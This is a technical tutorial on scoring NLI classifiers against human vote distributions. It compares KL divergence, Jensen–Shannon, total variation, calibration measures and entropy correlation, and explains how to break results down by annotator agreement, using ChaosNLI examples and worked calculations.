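A model that gives entailment a probability of 0.9 scores worse here than a guess that gives every label the same probability. Raising entailment to 0.99 nearly triples the score, because the probability of neutral falls from 0.09 to 0.009. Each tenfold fall in a label's probability adds *p*ᵢ ln 10 to the score, which is 1.15 for a label with half the votes.

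The scores are easier to read as exp(−KL), which is a geometric average over the votes. Each vote contributes the probability the model assigned to its label, divided by that label's true share. The average is 0.90 for the first prediction, 0.67 for the uniform guess, 0.57 for the third prediction and 0.19 for the last.

### Cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes

Since ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) = ln *p*ᵢ − ln *q*ᵢ, the sum splits into two parts:

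KL(*p*‖*q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ − H(*p*)

The first part is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q* over the votes. The second is the entropy of the votes, which is the same for every model. For the first prediction in the table, the cross-entropy is 0.799 and the entropy is 0.693, so the KL divergence is 0.105 (subtracted before rounding).

For a perfect prediction, the cross-entropy equals H(*p*) and KL is zero, however much people disagree. The cross-entropy of a perfect prediction therefore varies with disagreement. It is 0.693 on the parachute item and 0.254 on the headphones item, where 93 of 100 people chose neutral. Even a perfect model would have a higher average cross-entropy on contested items than on clear ones.

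KL divergence and cross-entropy rank models identically on a fixed set of items, because the entropy of the votes, H(*p*), is the same for every model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which compares image classifiers with human votes, therefore treats the two measures as closely related and uses KL as a secondary summary.

KL is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1 for every positive *x*, with equality only at *x* = 1. If the sums run over the labels with at least one vote, then

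−KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ≤ Σ *p*ᵢ (*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ − 1) = Σ *q*ᵢ − 1 ≤ 0

Equality requires *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ for every label, so only an exact match scores zero.

### Why the votes come first

KL is not symmetric. The reverse, KL(*q*‖*p*), weights each label by the model's probability instead of the annotators' share. Both directions are zero only at an exact match, but they penalize errors differently. For votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.956 in the forward direction and the uniform guess scores 0.201, so the confident prediction is almost five times as bad. In the reverse direction the scores are 0.424 and 0.241, so it is less than twice as bad. The gap is smaller because the confident model gives neutral almost no probability, so the reverse sum gives almost no weight to its error there.

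Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer forward KL because it heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out a label that annotators chose. They say reverse KL drives a model towards a single label. That happens when the model cannot match the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A model that can assign any probabilities to the three labels can match the votes exactly. For votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is 0.511 if the model puts all its probability on the first label, and zero if it matches the votes.

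Reverse KL is also impractical because it is infinite whenever a prediction gives any probability to a label without votes. Nobody chose contradiction for the parachute item, so the near-perfect prediction (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) would score infinity, while (1, 0, 0) would score 0.693. A softmax gives every label some probability, so every softmax classifier would score infinity on this item.

### Zeros and smoothing constants

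Forward KL is infinite when the model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose. This can happen when the label never appears in the model's repeated answers, when the model writes 0% for it, or when it is missing from a list of the most probable tokens. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every probability, but researchers have not agreed on its size. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) added 10⁻⁵ in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added 10⁻¹⁰, and only when a computation returned infinity.

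The choice matters a great deal. If a model puts all its probability on the label with the most votes, and the evaluator replaces its zeros by a constant ε, the score is approximately

KL ≈ (1 − *p*_top) ln(1/ε) − H(*p*)

where *p*_top is that label's share of the votes. On the parachute item this comes to 5.06 with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10.82 with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, for the same prediction of (1, 0, 0).

Most of the KL score in one published comparison comes from the constant ε. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several sources of labels with the hundred votes on each of 341 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. The original single label scored a KL of 9.288. Its total variation distance from the votes, which is 1 − *p*_top for a one-label prediction, was 0.435, and the average entropy of the votes was 0.735 nats. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 0.435 × 23.03 − 0.735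 = 9.28, almost exactly the published score. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it would give 4.27.

Zeros also distort averages. If 99 items score 0.05 and one scores 10.82, the mean is 0.16, about three times the mean without that item. The distortion is larger in a smaller set of items. It helps to report the constant, the number of items with a zero on a label that annotators chose, and the median next to the mean. Avoiding false zeros, by reading token probabilities or drawing more samples, is better.

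### Is the uniform guess too good?

Jiang and colleagues doubted that differences in KL mean anything when models do worse than a uniform guess. They had at least ten people annotate each of 122 MNLI items and explain their choices. Then they gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) a prompt with 16 or 32 worked examples and asked for the probability of each label on new items. The uniform guess scored a KL of 0.348, and GPT-3 did worse, scoring between 0.682 and 1.302.

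Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the score tended to improve as the predictions became more spread out. When GPT-3 had to write explanations before its answer, its predictions had an average entropy of 0.899 and a KL of 0.682. Without explanations, the figures were 0.579 and 1.302, and GPT-3 wrongly gave some label a probability of zero on 40% of the items. The researchers argue that the definition of KL explains the pattern, since it penalizes a false zero far more than a vague guess, and that the uniform guess's good score does not make it a strong prediction.

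The logarithmic score is strictly proper. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that the expected value of such a score is lowest if and only if the predictions are the true probabilities. Suppose an evaluator draws one vote at random and gives the model a score of −ln *q* for that vote's label. The expected score is the cross-entropy, which by the inequality above is lowest only at *q* = *p*. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by hedging more than the votes justify. The uniform guess beats a confident model only when the confident model gives the votes less probability on average, which is a real defect in a forecast of votes.

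How well the uniform guess scores also depends on the items. Its score is ln 3 − H(*p*), which is 1.099 on a unanimous item and approaches zero as the votes approach an even split. Nie and colleagues report that it scores 0.546 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and 0.356 on the MNLI part, where people disagree more. It looks strong on ChaosNLI because the dataset consists of disputed items.

The objection is still partly right, because strict propriety determines which prediction is best but not how to rank two wrong ones. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, a false zero on a label with a tenth of the votes adds 0.92 to an item's score, which is more than the 0.62 difference between the best and worst GPT-3 settings. The scores also varied widely over the three test sets, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.52 for those two settings. So the KL gap between them mostly reflects how often GPT-3 wrote a zero,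 rather than the finer shape of its predictions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues read the answer-letter scores of Llama 3 70B and softened them with a temperature of 20. The model's KL divergence was 0.231, better than the 0.364 for a uniform guess on the same items. When models give no answer zero probability and beat the uniform guess, a KL gap of 0.1 means that one model gave the votes about 10% more probability on average than the other.

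### Other distances on the same item

Several measures avoid infinite scores. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*)

It is symmetric, and it stays finite because *m* is positive wherever *p* or *q* is. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities, and total variation distance is half of it. The soft Brier score is the sum of the squared differences, and Kohli (2026) reports it alongside KL in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. All of these are zero for an exact match.

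| Prediction for the parachute item | KL | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | Total variation | Manhattan | Soft Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.405 | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.564 | 0.111 | 0.410 | 0.820 | 0.328 |
| (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) | 1.667 | 0.195 | 0.491 | 0.982 | 0.481 |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.216 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

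The prediction (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) scores better than the uniform guess under Jensen–Shannon divergence but worse under the other measures. Jensen–Shannon penalizes the uniform guess for putting a third of its probability on contradiction more than it penalizes the confident model for putting so little on neutral. Jensen–Shannon and KL also differ sharply at extreme confidence. Raising confidence from 99% to 100% increases Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.195 to 0.216, while KL goes from 1.667 to infinity.

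Total variation distance is the easiest to explain, since it is the amount of probability that would have to move from one label to another to make the distributions equal. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) call 1 minus this distance "soft accuracy", the share of the vote distribution that the model predicts correctly. The distance doesn't depend on where the misplaced probability goes. The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) are both 0.1 away from the parachute votes, even though the second puts probability on a label that nobody chose. Their KL scores are 0.020 and 0.105.

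Kurniawan and colleagues also prove that Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits is never greater than total variation distance, so 1 minus the divergence is at least as high as soft accuracy. For the prediction (1, 0, 0), soft accuracy is 0.50 but 1 minus the divergence is 0.69, which looks high for a model that missed half of the votes. The researchers recommend reporting both scores and relying on soft accuracy when the score must be easy to interpret.

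Whether a source of labels scores better than a uniform guess can depend on the measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues also had labels from four linguists for the 341 MNLI items. Below are the scores for the linguists' label shares and the uniform guess against the hundred crowd votes. Jensen–Shannon is reported as a distance, the square root of the divergence.

| | KL | Jensen–Shannon distance | Total variation |
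|---|---|---|---|
| Four linguists | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| Uniform guess | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 |

With only four votes, a label that 10% of people would choose often gets none, and KL scores that as a prediction that nobody would choose it. The linguists' shares deserve a bad score as a literal forecast, but 3.604 makes no sense as a measure of how well the linguists understood the sentences, and the other two measures give a more sensible ranking.

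*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that predict disagreement. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy, but the organisers switched to Manhattan distance for the 2025 NLI data, citing Rizzi and colleagues, who found several counterintuitive properties in cross-entropy. Rizzi and colleagues support Manhattan distance for tasks with two labels but warn that the measures they examined have limits with more than two, so the case for using it on NLI is weaker. Annotators in the competition could choose several labels for one item, so the shares of annotators choosing each label need not sum to 1. The organisers therefore adapted the distance to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

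### One abbreviation, four numbers

Papers use "JSD" for both the Jensen–Shannon divergence and its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Some use natural logarithms and others use base 2. Jiang and colleagues give an example with votes of (0, 0.15, 0.85), a prediction of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and a JSD of 0.59, which is the distance with natural logarithms. The distance with base 2 is 0.71 for the same pair, and the divergence is 0.35 nats or 0.51 bits. Kurniawan and colleagues use the divergence with base 2, so their JSD would be 0.51.

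The upper limit changes too. The divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. The distance cannot exceed 1 with base 2, or 0.833 with natural logarithms. Jiang and colleagues correctly say that their JSD lies between 0 and 1, but it cannot reach 1. Multiplying a distance computed with natural logarithms by 1.201 converts it to base 2. However, an average distance is not enough to recover the average divergence, because the mean of the squares is not the square of the mean.

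A single paper can mix units. For the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues give an average entropy of 0.80, which is in bits, and a KL of 0.546 for the uniform guess, which is in nats. The KL of a uniform guess over three labels is ln 3 minus the entropy of the votes, so the average entropy is ln 3 − 0.546 = 0.553 nats, or 0.80 bits.

Total variation has a similar problem, because some papers skip the halving. In the main results of Jiang and colleagues, predicting the majority label has an average "total variation distance" of 0.697. That is impossible with three labels, because the top label has at least a third of the votes, so the distance can't exceed 0.667. The figures must be Manhattan distances, which aren't halved, although the paper's worked examples do use the halved version. Readers comparing papers can recompute one known case, such as the uniform guess, to check which version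 a column reports.

### Why calibration error fails here

Researchers often judge a model's probabilities by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort items into bins by the probability of the model's top label. In each bin they compare the average of that probability (the confidence) with the share of items on which the top label is correct (the accuracy):

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

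Here *n*ₘ is the number of items in bin *m* and *N* is the total. For NLI, "correct" means that the top label is the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that ECE is misleading when annotators disagree. They consider an oracle that predicts the exact vote shares for each item. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the majority label's share of the votes, which is below 1 whenever anyone dissents. The oracle's ECE is therefore the average share of dissenting votes.

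Baan and colleagues computed this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a classifier they had fine-tuned on SNLI. They also tested RoBERTa after temperature scaling, using the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items, 2.0.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature 2.0 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
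| DistCE (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Size of EntCE (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to assign probability 1 to the majority label on every item, including the parachute item, where the votes split 50–50.

Kohli's experiments show the same conflict in trained models. A classifier trained on full vote distributions had a lower KL from the votes than one trained on majority labels (0.136 against 0.226), but a worse ECE (0.098 against 0.036).

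The other three measures in the table are the replacements that Baan and colleagues propose. All of them work item by item, without bins.

**DistCE**, the human distribution calibration error, is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, but this holds only if the evaluator knows the exact vote distribution. Suppose 60% of people would choose entailment and 40% neutral, and the evaluator has a single vote. The distance from that vote is 1 minus the probability of its label, so the honest forecast (0.6, 0.4, 0) has an expected distance of 0.48, while the overconfident (1, 0, 0) has a lower one, 0.40. The logarithmic score does not have this problem, since its expected value is 0.673 for the honest forecast and 0.984 for (0.9, 0.1, 0). DistCE is therefore risky on data with few votes per item.

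**EntCE**, the human entropy calibration error, is the entropy of the model's distribution minus the entropy of the votes. It is positive when the model's distribution is more spread out than the votes and negative when it is more concentrated. Positive and negative errors cancel in a plain average, so Baan and colleagues, and later Pavlovic and Poesio, average the absolute values. The signed average is also useful because it shows the direction of the error. For RoBERTa, temperature scaling gave the best ECE but moved the average EntCE from −0.26 to 0.12, turning an overconfident model into an underconfident one.

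**RankCS**, the human ranking calibration score, is the share of items on which the model puts all three labels in the same order as the votes. Temperature never changes the model's order, so both versions of RoBERTa score 0.62. A model can fail an item over small differences in votes that may be due to chance. The pistols item got 94 votes for entailment, 5 for neutral and 1 for contradiction, and a model that predicted (0.94, 0.01, 0.05) would fail it, although its DistCE is only 0.04. Baan and colleagues also don't specify how to handle ties, which affects every item where two labels got no votes.

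ECE can also be repaired instead of replaced. For each label, Kohli's version, Dist-ECE, sorts items into bins by the label's predicted probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the average share of votes. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a calibration measure for yes-or-no labels that needs only one soft label per item. Averaging within bins can hide errors. If a model gives entailment a probability of 0.5 on two items whose entailment vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1, both predictions are wrong, but the bin averages match.

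Pavlovic and Poesio report cross-entropy, Jensen–Shannon divergence, Manhattan distance, DistCE and EntCE side by side because there is no definitive standard for this kind of evaluation.

### Entropy correlation

A model can lower its average KL without learning anything about which items people dispute. Kohli showed this with label smoothing, a training method that mixes the majority label with the same amount of uniform probability for every item. When a fifth of each target's probability was spread evenly across the labels, KL fell from 0.226 to 0.175. The model had become less confident on every item, which lowers KL on the disputed ones.

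Entropy correlation tests whether the model's hesitation falls on the right items. The evaluator computes the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the model's probabilities for each item, and then the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

*r* = Σⱼ (H(*p*ⱼ) − H̄ₚ)(H(*q*ⱼ) − H̄_q) / √[Σⱼ (H(*p*ⱼ) − H̄ₚ)² · Σⱼ (H(*q*ⱼ) − H̄_q)²]

Here *j* runs over the items and the barred symbols are averages over all of them. A value of 1 means that the model's entropy rises exactly linearly with the annotators', and 0 means no linear relationship. In Kohli's experiment, label smoothing left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.483 with it and 0.487 without. The uniform guess, which is hard to beat on KL, has an undefined entropy correlation because its entropy never varies and the formula divides by zero. The base of the logarithm cancels out, so mixing nats and bits doesn't affect the correlation.

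The entropy correlation ignores which labels receive the probability. A model that gave the headphones item 0.93 for entailment and 0.07 for neutral, the reverse of the votes, would match the annotators' entropy exactly but have a KL of 2.22. A model whose entropy is always half the annotators' would get a perfect correlation, even though its predictions would be far too confident. The correlation also depends on the range of entropies in the dataset. ChaosNLI has few unanimous items, and a narrow range usually lowers a correlation, so a value from ChaosNLI is not comparable with one from a full development set.

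Kurniawan and colleagues measured the correlations between the scores on randomly generated pairs of vote and prediction tables, with 10 or 100 labels. Soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score correlated at 0.92 or more. Entropy correlation, which they call an outlier, had almost no relationship with any other measure, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.16. Their predictions were random and independent of the votes, so real models may show a closer link. Still, the result fits the definitions, because KL and the distances measure error on each item, while entropy correlation measures whether the model's uncertainty rises and falls with disagreement across items. An evaluator needs to see both a low KL and a high entropy correlation to say that a model predicts the votes and identifies the disputed items.

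## How are items grouped by agreement, and how is the breakdown computed?

A mean KL over a whole dataset mixes items on which nearly everyone agreed with items on which the votes split in half. A model that is almost certain about every item will do well where people agree and badly where they don't, and a single mean shows neither result. A breakdown sorts the items into groups by how people voted and gives each group its own mean:

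KL(*g*) = (1/*n*_g) Σⱼ KL(*p*ⱼ‖*q*ⱼ)

Here *j* runs over the *n*_g items in group *g*. The overall mean is the average of the group means, weighted by group size, so it changes with the mix of items even if the model doesn't. Researchers form the groups in several ways, each of which obscures some information.

### Agreement patterns

Five votes across three labels give 21 possible vote counts, which reduce to five patterns if we ignore which label received which number of votes. In the table, 410 means four votes for entailment, one for neutral and none for contradiction.

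| Pattern | Vote counts | Number of counts | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 500, 050, 005 | 3 | 0 |
| 4-1-0 | 410, 401, 140, 041, 104, 014 | 6 | 0.500 |
| 3-2-0 | 320, 302, 230, 032, 203, 023 | 6 | 0.673 |
| 3-1-1 | 311, 131, 113 | 3 | 0.950 |
| 2-2-1 | 221, 212, 122 | 3 | 1.055 |

Some researchers group different vote splits together. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2020) measures consensus as the share of annotators who chose the majority label, so 3-2-0 and 3-1-1 both score 0.6. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each turn of a dialogue and sorted the turns into "full" agreement, "majority" (three or four matching ratings) and "plurality" (two). When a language model rated the turns on a numerical scale, its agreement with the winning human rating was 0.63 for full, 0.38 for majority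 and 0.34 for plurality. Because the majority group combines 4-1 and 3-2 votes, these figures don't show whether a single dissenter makes a turn hard to judge.

A pattern also doesn't show why people chose their labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied two sets of MNLI items whose annotators had explained their choices, and sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. In one example, two annotators both argue that the premise doesn't mention something, but one concludes neutral and the other contradiction. The study grouped items by the votes of four annotators, into 4-0-0, 3-1-0, 2-2-0 and 2-1-1. In one dataset, VariErr, agreement on the kind of reasoning fell steadily across these groups, from 0.76 to 0.50. In the other, LiveNLI, agreement was 0.62, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.54, so people who split two against two agreed on the reasoning almost as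 much as people who chose the same label.

Grouping items by vote pattern works only when each item has few votes. A hundred votes over three labels can be split in 5,151 ways, or 884 if we ignore which label received which count, so ChaosNLI needs coarser groups.

### Which labels compete

The 3-2-0 pattern covers splits between entailment and neutral as well as splits between entailment and contradiction. An evaluator can separate these by grouping items according to which labels have, for example, at least a fifth of the votes. An item then has one dominant label, a two-way split (entailment and neutral, neutral and contradiction, or entailment and contradiction), or a three-way split. The parachute item (50 entailment, 50 neutral) goes in the entailment and neutral group, and the "Sorry" item (48 entailment, 40 contradiction, 12 neutral) goes in the entailment and contradiction group.

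*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) describes the errors of model judges on ChaosNLI along two axes that would also work for votes. Leaving out a scaling constant, polarity is the entailment share minus the contradiction share, and neutrality is twice the neutral share minus the other two shares. The parachute item has a polarity of 0.5 and a neutrality of 0.5, while the "Sorry" item has 0.08 and −0.64. The "Sorry" item's polarity is near zero because entailment and contradiction almost cancel out, and its neutrality is strongly negative because few people chose neutral.

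Items that split annotators between entailment and contradiction should have their own group because averaging can hide the split. Zhang (2021), in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding*, gives an example from the CommitmentBank, a set of 1,200 passages for which people rated how certain the speaker is that a clause is true, from −3 to 3. One item has the ratings 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, −3, −3 and −3. The average is 0.25, which would usually be labeled neutral, although only one of the eight people chose zero.

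Grouping by competing labels hides how close the contest was. Votes of 80-20 and 50-50 between entailment and neutral go into the same group.

### Entropy bins

Entropy orders items more finely, and evaluators can divide them at fixed entropy values or at quantiles of the dataset. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) uses fixed values. It labels items below 0.4 nats "clean", items from 0.4 to 0.7 "ambiguous", and the rest "contested". In the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, 25.0% of the items are clean, 50.6% are ambiguous and 24.4% are contested.

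The group names can be misleading. Steele describes clean items as those with at least 80% agreement, but an 80-20 vote has an entropy of 0.500, which is too high for the clean group. A clean item needs at least 87 out of 100 votes for one label. The parachute item's entropy of 0.693 nats is the highest possible for a vote split between two labels, but it falls just under the upper cut-off, so the item is not contested, while a 75-13-12 vote, with an entropy of 0.735, is. Every contested item has votes for all three labels, but the votes need not be evenly split. Steele found the same trend with three and four equal-sized bins, so the conclusions there don't depend on these cut-offs.

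Equal-sized bins avoid arbitrary cut-offs and tiny groups. Nie and colleagues combined the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI and split them at quantiles of entropy, and Kohli sorted 467 test items into thirds. But "low entropy" then means low relative to that dataset. Only a quarter of ChaosNLI's SNLI items are clean by Steele's definition, so their lowest third must include items above 0.4 nats, which would probably be among the more disputed items in the full SNLI development set.

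Choi also uses the majority margin, the largest share minus the second largest. It is 0 for the parachute item, 0.08 for "Sorry", 0.86 for headphones and 0.89 for pistols, so the two disputed items have similar margins. But the margin leaves out the third label's share, so votes of 50-50-0 and 34-33-33 get nearly the same value.

### Thresholds, and any disagreement at all

A simpler method is to call an item agreed if one label has at least 80% of the votes. Earlier work on the CommitmentBank discarded every item that failed such a test. Zhang kept these items as a fourth class, "Disagreement", but found the 80% rule too strict. For example, an item with six ratings of 0, one of 1 and one of −2 failed because it had only 75% agreement, although hardly anyone disputed it. Zhang also accepted items whose ratings had a variance of at most 1 and an average clearly in the range of one label.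 This change moved 59 items out of the disagreement class, 48 of them to neutral, and left 585 of the 1,200 items in that class.

A threshold separates nearly identical items, such as votes of 79-21 and 81-19, and groups together very different ones, such as votes of 79-21 and 34-33-33.

The strictest division separates items on which everyone agreed from all the others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses it to test whether models' answers vary more on texts that human coders labelled differently. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, based their evaluation on it because good results on easy, unanimous items can hide failures on the others, and vice versa. They worked with images of digits instead of sentences. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure"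 for every digit from 0 to 9. They then trained small networks on different kinds of labels and computed the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, separately for unanimous images and for the rest. These are the results for one network, LeNet, on handwritten digits, averaged over six training runs.

| Labels used in training | Unanimous images | Images with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
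| Original single labels | 0.178 | 2.214 |
| Majority labels from the new annotators | 0.175 | 1.661 |
| Vote shares from the new annotators | 0.181 | 0.669 |

Training on vote shares improved scores only on the images where people disagreed. On the unanimous images, all three scores are within a standard deviation of each other. An overall mean would have shown a moderate gain without showing where it occurred.

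Whether an item counts as unanimous depends on how many people voted. The number of annotators per image ranged from three to ten. If a tenth of all people would dissent on an image, three annotators will all agree 73% of the time, but ten will all agree only 35% of the time. With a hundred votes, an item on which only 1% of people would dissent has a 63% chance of getting at least one dissenting vote. Grouping by unanimity also can't separate the four running items, since all of them have some disagreement.

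| Item | Votes | Competing labels | Steele's entropy group | At least 80% agreement | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | N93 E7 | none | clean | yes | yes |
| Pistols | E94 N5 C1 | none | clean | yes | yes |
| Parachute | E50 N50 | entailment, neutral | ambiguous | no | yes |
| "Sorry" | E48 C40 N12 | entailment, contradiction | contested | no | yes |

### A breakdown of four items

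The 80% threshold puts the headphones and pistols items in a clear group and the parachute and "Sorry" items in a disputed group. Suppose two models both rank the leading label first on every item, with entailment counted as the leading label for the tied parachute item. The confident model always gives that label a probability of 0.94 and each of the other two 0.03. The cautious model always gives it 0.6 and each of the others 0.2.

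On the headphones item, the confident model's KL is 0.93 ln(0.93/0.94) + 0.07 ln(0.07/0.03) = −0.010 + 0.059 = 0.049. On the parachute item, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.94) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.03) = −0.316 + 1.407 = 1.091. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| | Confident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 0.049 | 0.334 |
| Pistols | 0.015 | 0.323 |
| **Clear items, mean** | **0.032** | **0.328** |
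| Parachute | 1.091 | 0.367 |
| "Sorry" | 0.880 | 0.109 |
| **Disputed items, mean** | **0.985** | **0.238** |
| **All four items, mean** | **0.509** | **0.283** |

The cautious model has a much better overall mean than the confident model because its spread of probabilities is never very wrong. But like the confident model, it gives every item the same spread, so it doesn't distinguish disputed items from clear ones. On the clear items, its score is ten times worse than the confident model's. A model that gave 0.94 to the leading label on clear items and 0.6 on disputed ones would score 0.135 overall, about half the cautious model's mean.

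The overall ranking also depends on the mix of items. Two of these four are clear, but the confident model would have the better mean if more than about 72% of a dataset were clear items like these. The ranking of the two models could therefore reverse between ChaosNLI and a full development set, where annotators are unanimous or nearly so on most items, even if neither model's performance on either kind of item changed.

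### Separate votes for grouping and scoring

Five votes are a small sample, so an item can land in the wrong group by chance. The 3-2 votes on the parachute and headphones items became 50-50 and 93-7 when a hundred people voted. An evaluator with only the original votes would have called both items disputed and penalized a model for giving neutral a 93% probability on the headphones item.

Using the same votes to form the groups and to score the model makes this worse. If 90% of all people would choose entailment for an item and 10% neutral, five votes will be unanimous 59% of the time, split 4-1 33% of the time and split 3-2 8% of the time. When they are unanimous, the item joins the unanimous group with observed votes of (1, 0, 0). Against those votes, an accurate forecast of (0.9, 0.1, 0) has a KL of 0.105, while an overconfident forecast of (0.99, 0.01, 0) has a KL of 0.010. Against the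 true shares, the accurate forecast scores zero and the overconfident one scores 0.144. The evaluator has selected the item because its votes happened to miss the minority, and then penalizes the model for predicting a minority.

With a hundred votes the effect is much smaller, but it does not vanish. Li and colleagues treat the vote shares in ChaosNLI as an empirical target, not as an error-free measure of what all people would say, and items near the edge of a bin can still cross it by chance. The remedy is to divide the votes:

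1. List an item's 100 votes in random order and cut the list into two halves of 50.
2. Compute the entropy (or another grouping measure) from one half, and assign the item to a group.
3. Compute the model's KL against the vote shares in the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results. Several different shuffles make the outcome less dependent on one cut.

Some items will still be in the wrong group, which makes differences between groups harder to see, but the scoring votes are no longer biased in the same direction as the grouping error.

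Kohli divided ChaosNLI's votes for a related reason, to avoid scoring a model against votes it had learned from. Classifiers trained on vote distributions from 80 annotators and scored against the other 20 had a KL of 0.171, compared with 0.136 when Kohli used all 100 votes for both training and scoring. Smaller samples are noisier, and noise in the target raises the KL of every model, even a perfect one. Scores against 50 votes are therefore not comparable with published scores against 100, and an evaluator should score every model and baseline against the same votes.

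An evaluator can also keep the votes separate by grouping items by their five original votes and scoring against the hundred new ones, which came from other workers. This is of little use for ChaosNLI, where the original votes split only 3-2-0 or 3-1-1.

The full SNLI and MNLI development sets have no spare votes, but an evaluator can group each item by four of its votes and score the model on the fifth as −ln *q*, where *q* is the model's probability for that vote's label. Repeating this for each vote in turn uses all the data. The score is a cross-entropy rather than a KL divergence, because one vote isn't enough to measure how much people disagree, but it still ranks models fairly within a group. One of the five votes is the writer's own, so it may be better to hold out only the other four, one at a time.

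### What to report for each group

The breakdown starts with the number of items in each group. Kohli reports 157, 154 and 156 items for the three thirds of the test set, so each group mean rests on about 150 items rather than the full 467. Groups based on the five patterns are much less even in size because 2-2-1 votes are rare.

An interval shows how much the group mean depends on which items happened to be in the group. Evaluators usually compute it with the bootstrap, which draws *n*_g items from the group at random with replacement, computes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means forms the interval. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, resampled 1,000 ChaosNLI items 10,000 times to put an interval around a different statistic, the number of independent votes that a panel of models is worth. To compare two models, the evaluator should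 resample the per-item differences between their scores, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of items. With two items, as in the disputed group above, it can produce only three different means (0.880, 0.985 and 1.091 for the confident model).

Such an interval accounts only for variation from the choice of items. Kohli notes that it doesn't extend to other datasets or panels. It also leaves out differences between training runs, which Pavlovic and colleagues report as the standard deviation over their six runs.

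Each group also needs its own baselines, because the scale of KL changes with disagreement. The table below shows how two baselines score on the four items. One is the uniform guess, and the other gives every item the average vote shares of its group, or of all four items in the last row.

| | Confident model | Cautious model | Uniform guess | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 0.032 | 0.328 | 0.845 | 0.467 |
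| Disputed items | 0.985 | 0.238 | 0.265 | 0.201 |
| All four items | 0.509 | 0.283 | 0.555 | 0.404 |

The cautious model has a lower KL on disputed items than on clear ones, mostly because of the items themselves. The uniform guess also has a much lower KL on disputed items, as it always does when the votes are spread out. The cautious model removes 61% of the uniform guess's error on clear items and only 10% on disputed ones.

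The average vote distribution is a harder baseline to beat. It is the best possible forecast for someone who knows how people vote in general but hasn't read the sentences. Its score is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the items. It beats the cautious model on the disputed items, but with two items the comparison is too generous because each item supplies half of its own forecast. On a real dataset, the evaluator should take the average from separate items. In the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the new votes are about 30% entailment, 50% neutral and 20% contradiction. Using these shares as the forecast for every item gives a KL of about 0.475, compared with 0.546 for the uniform guess. Seven of the nine classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested did worse than 0.475.

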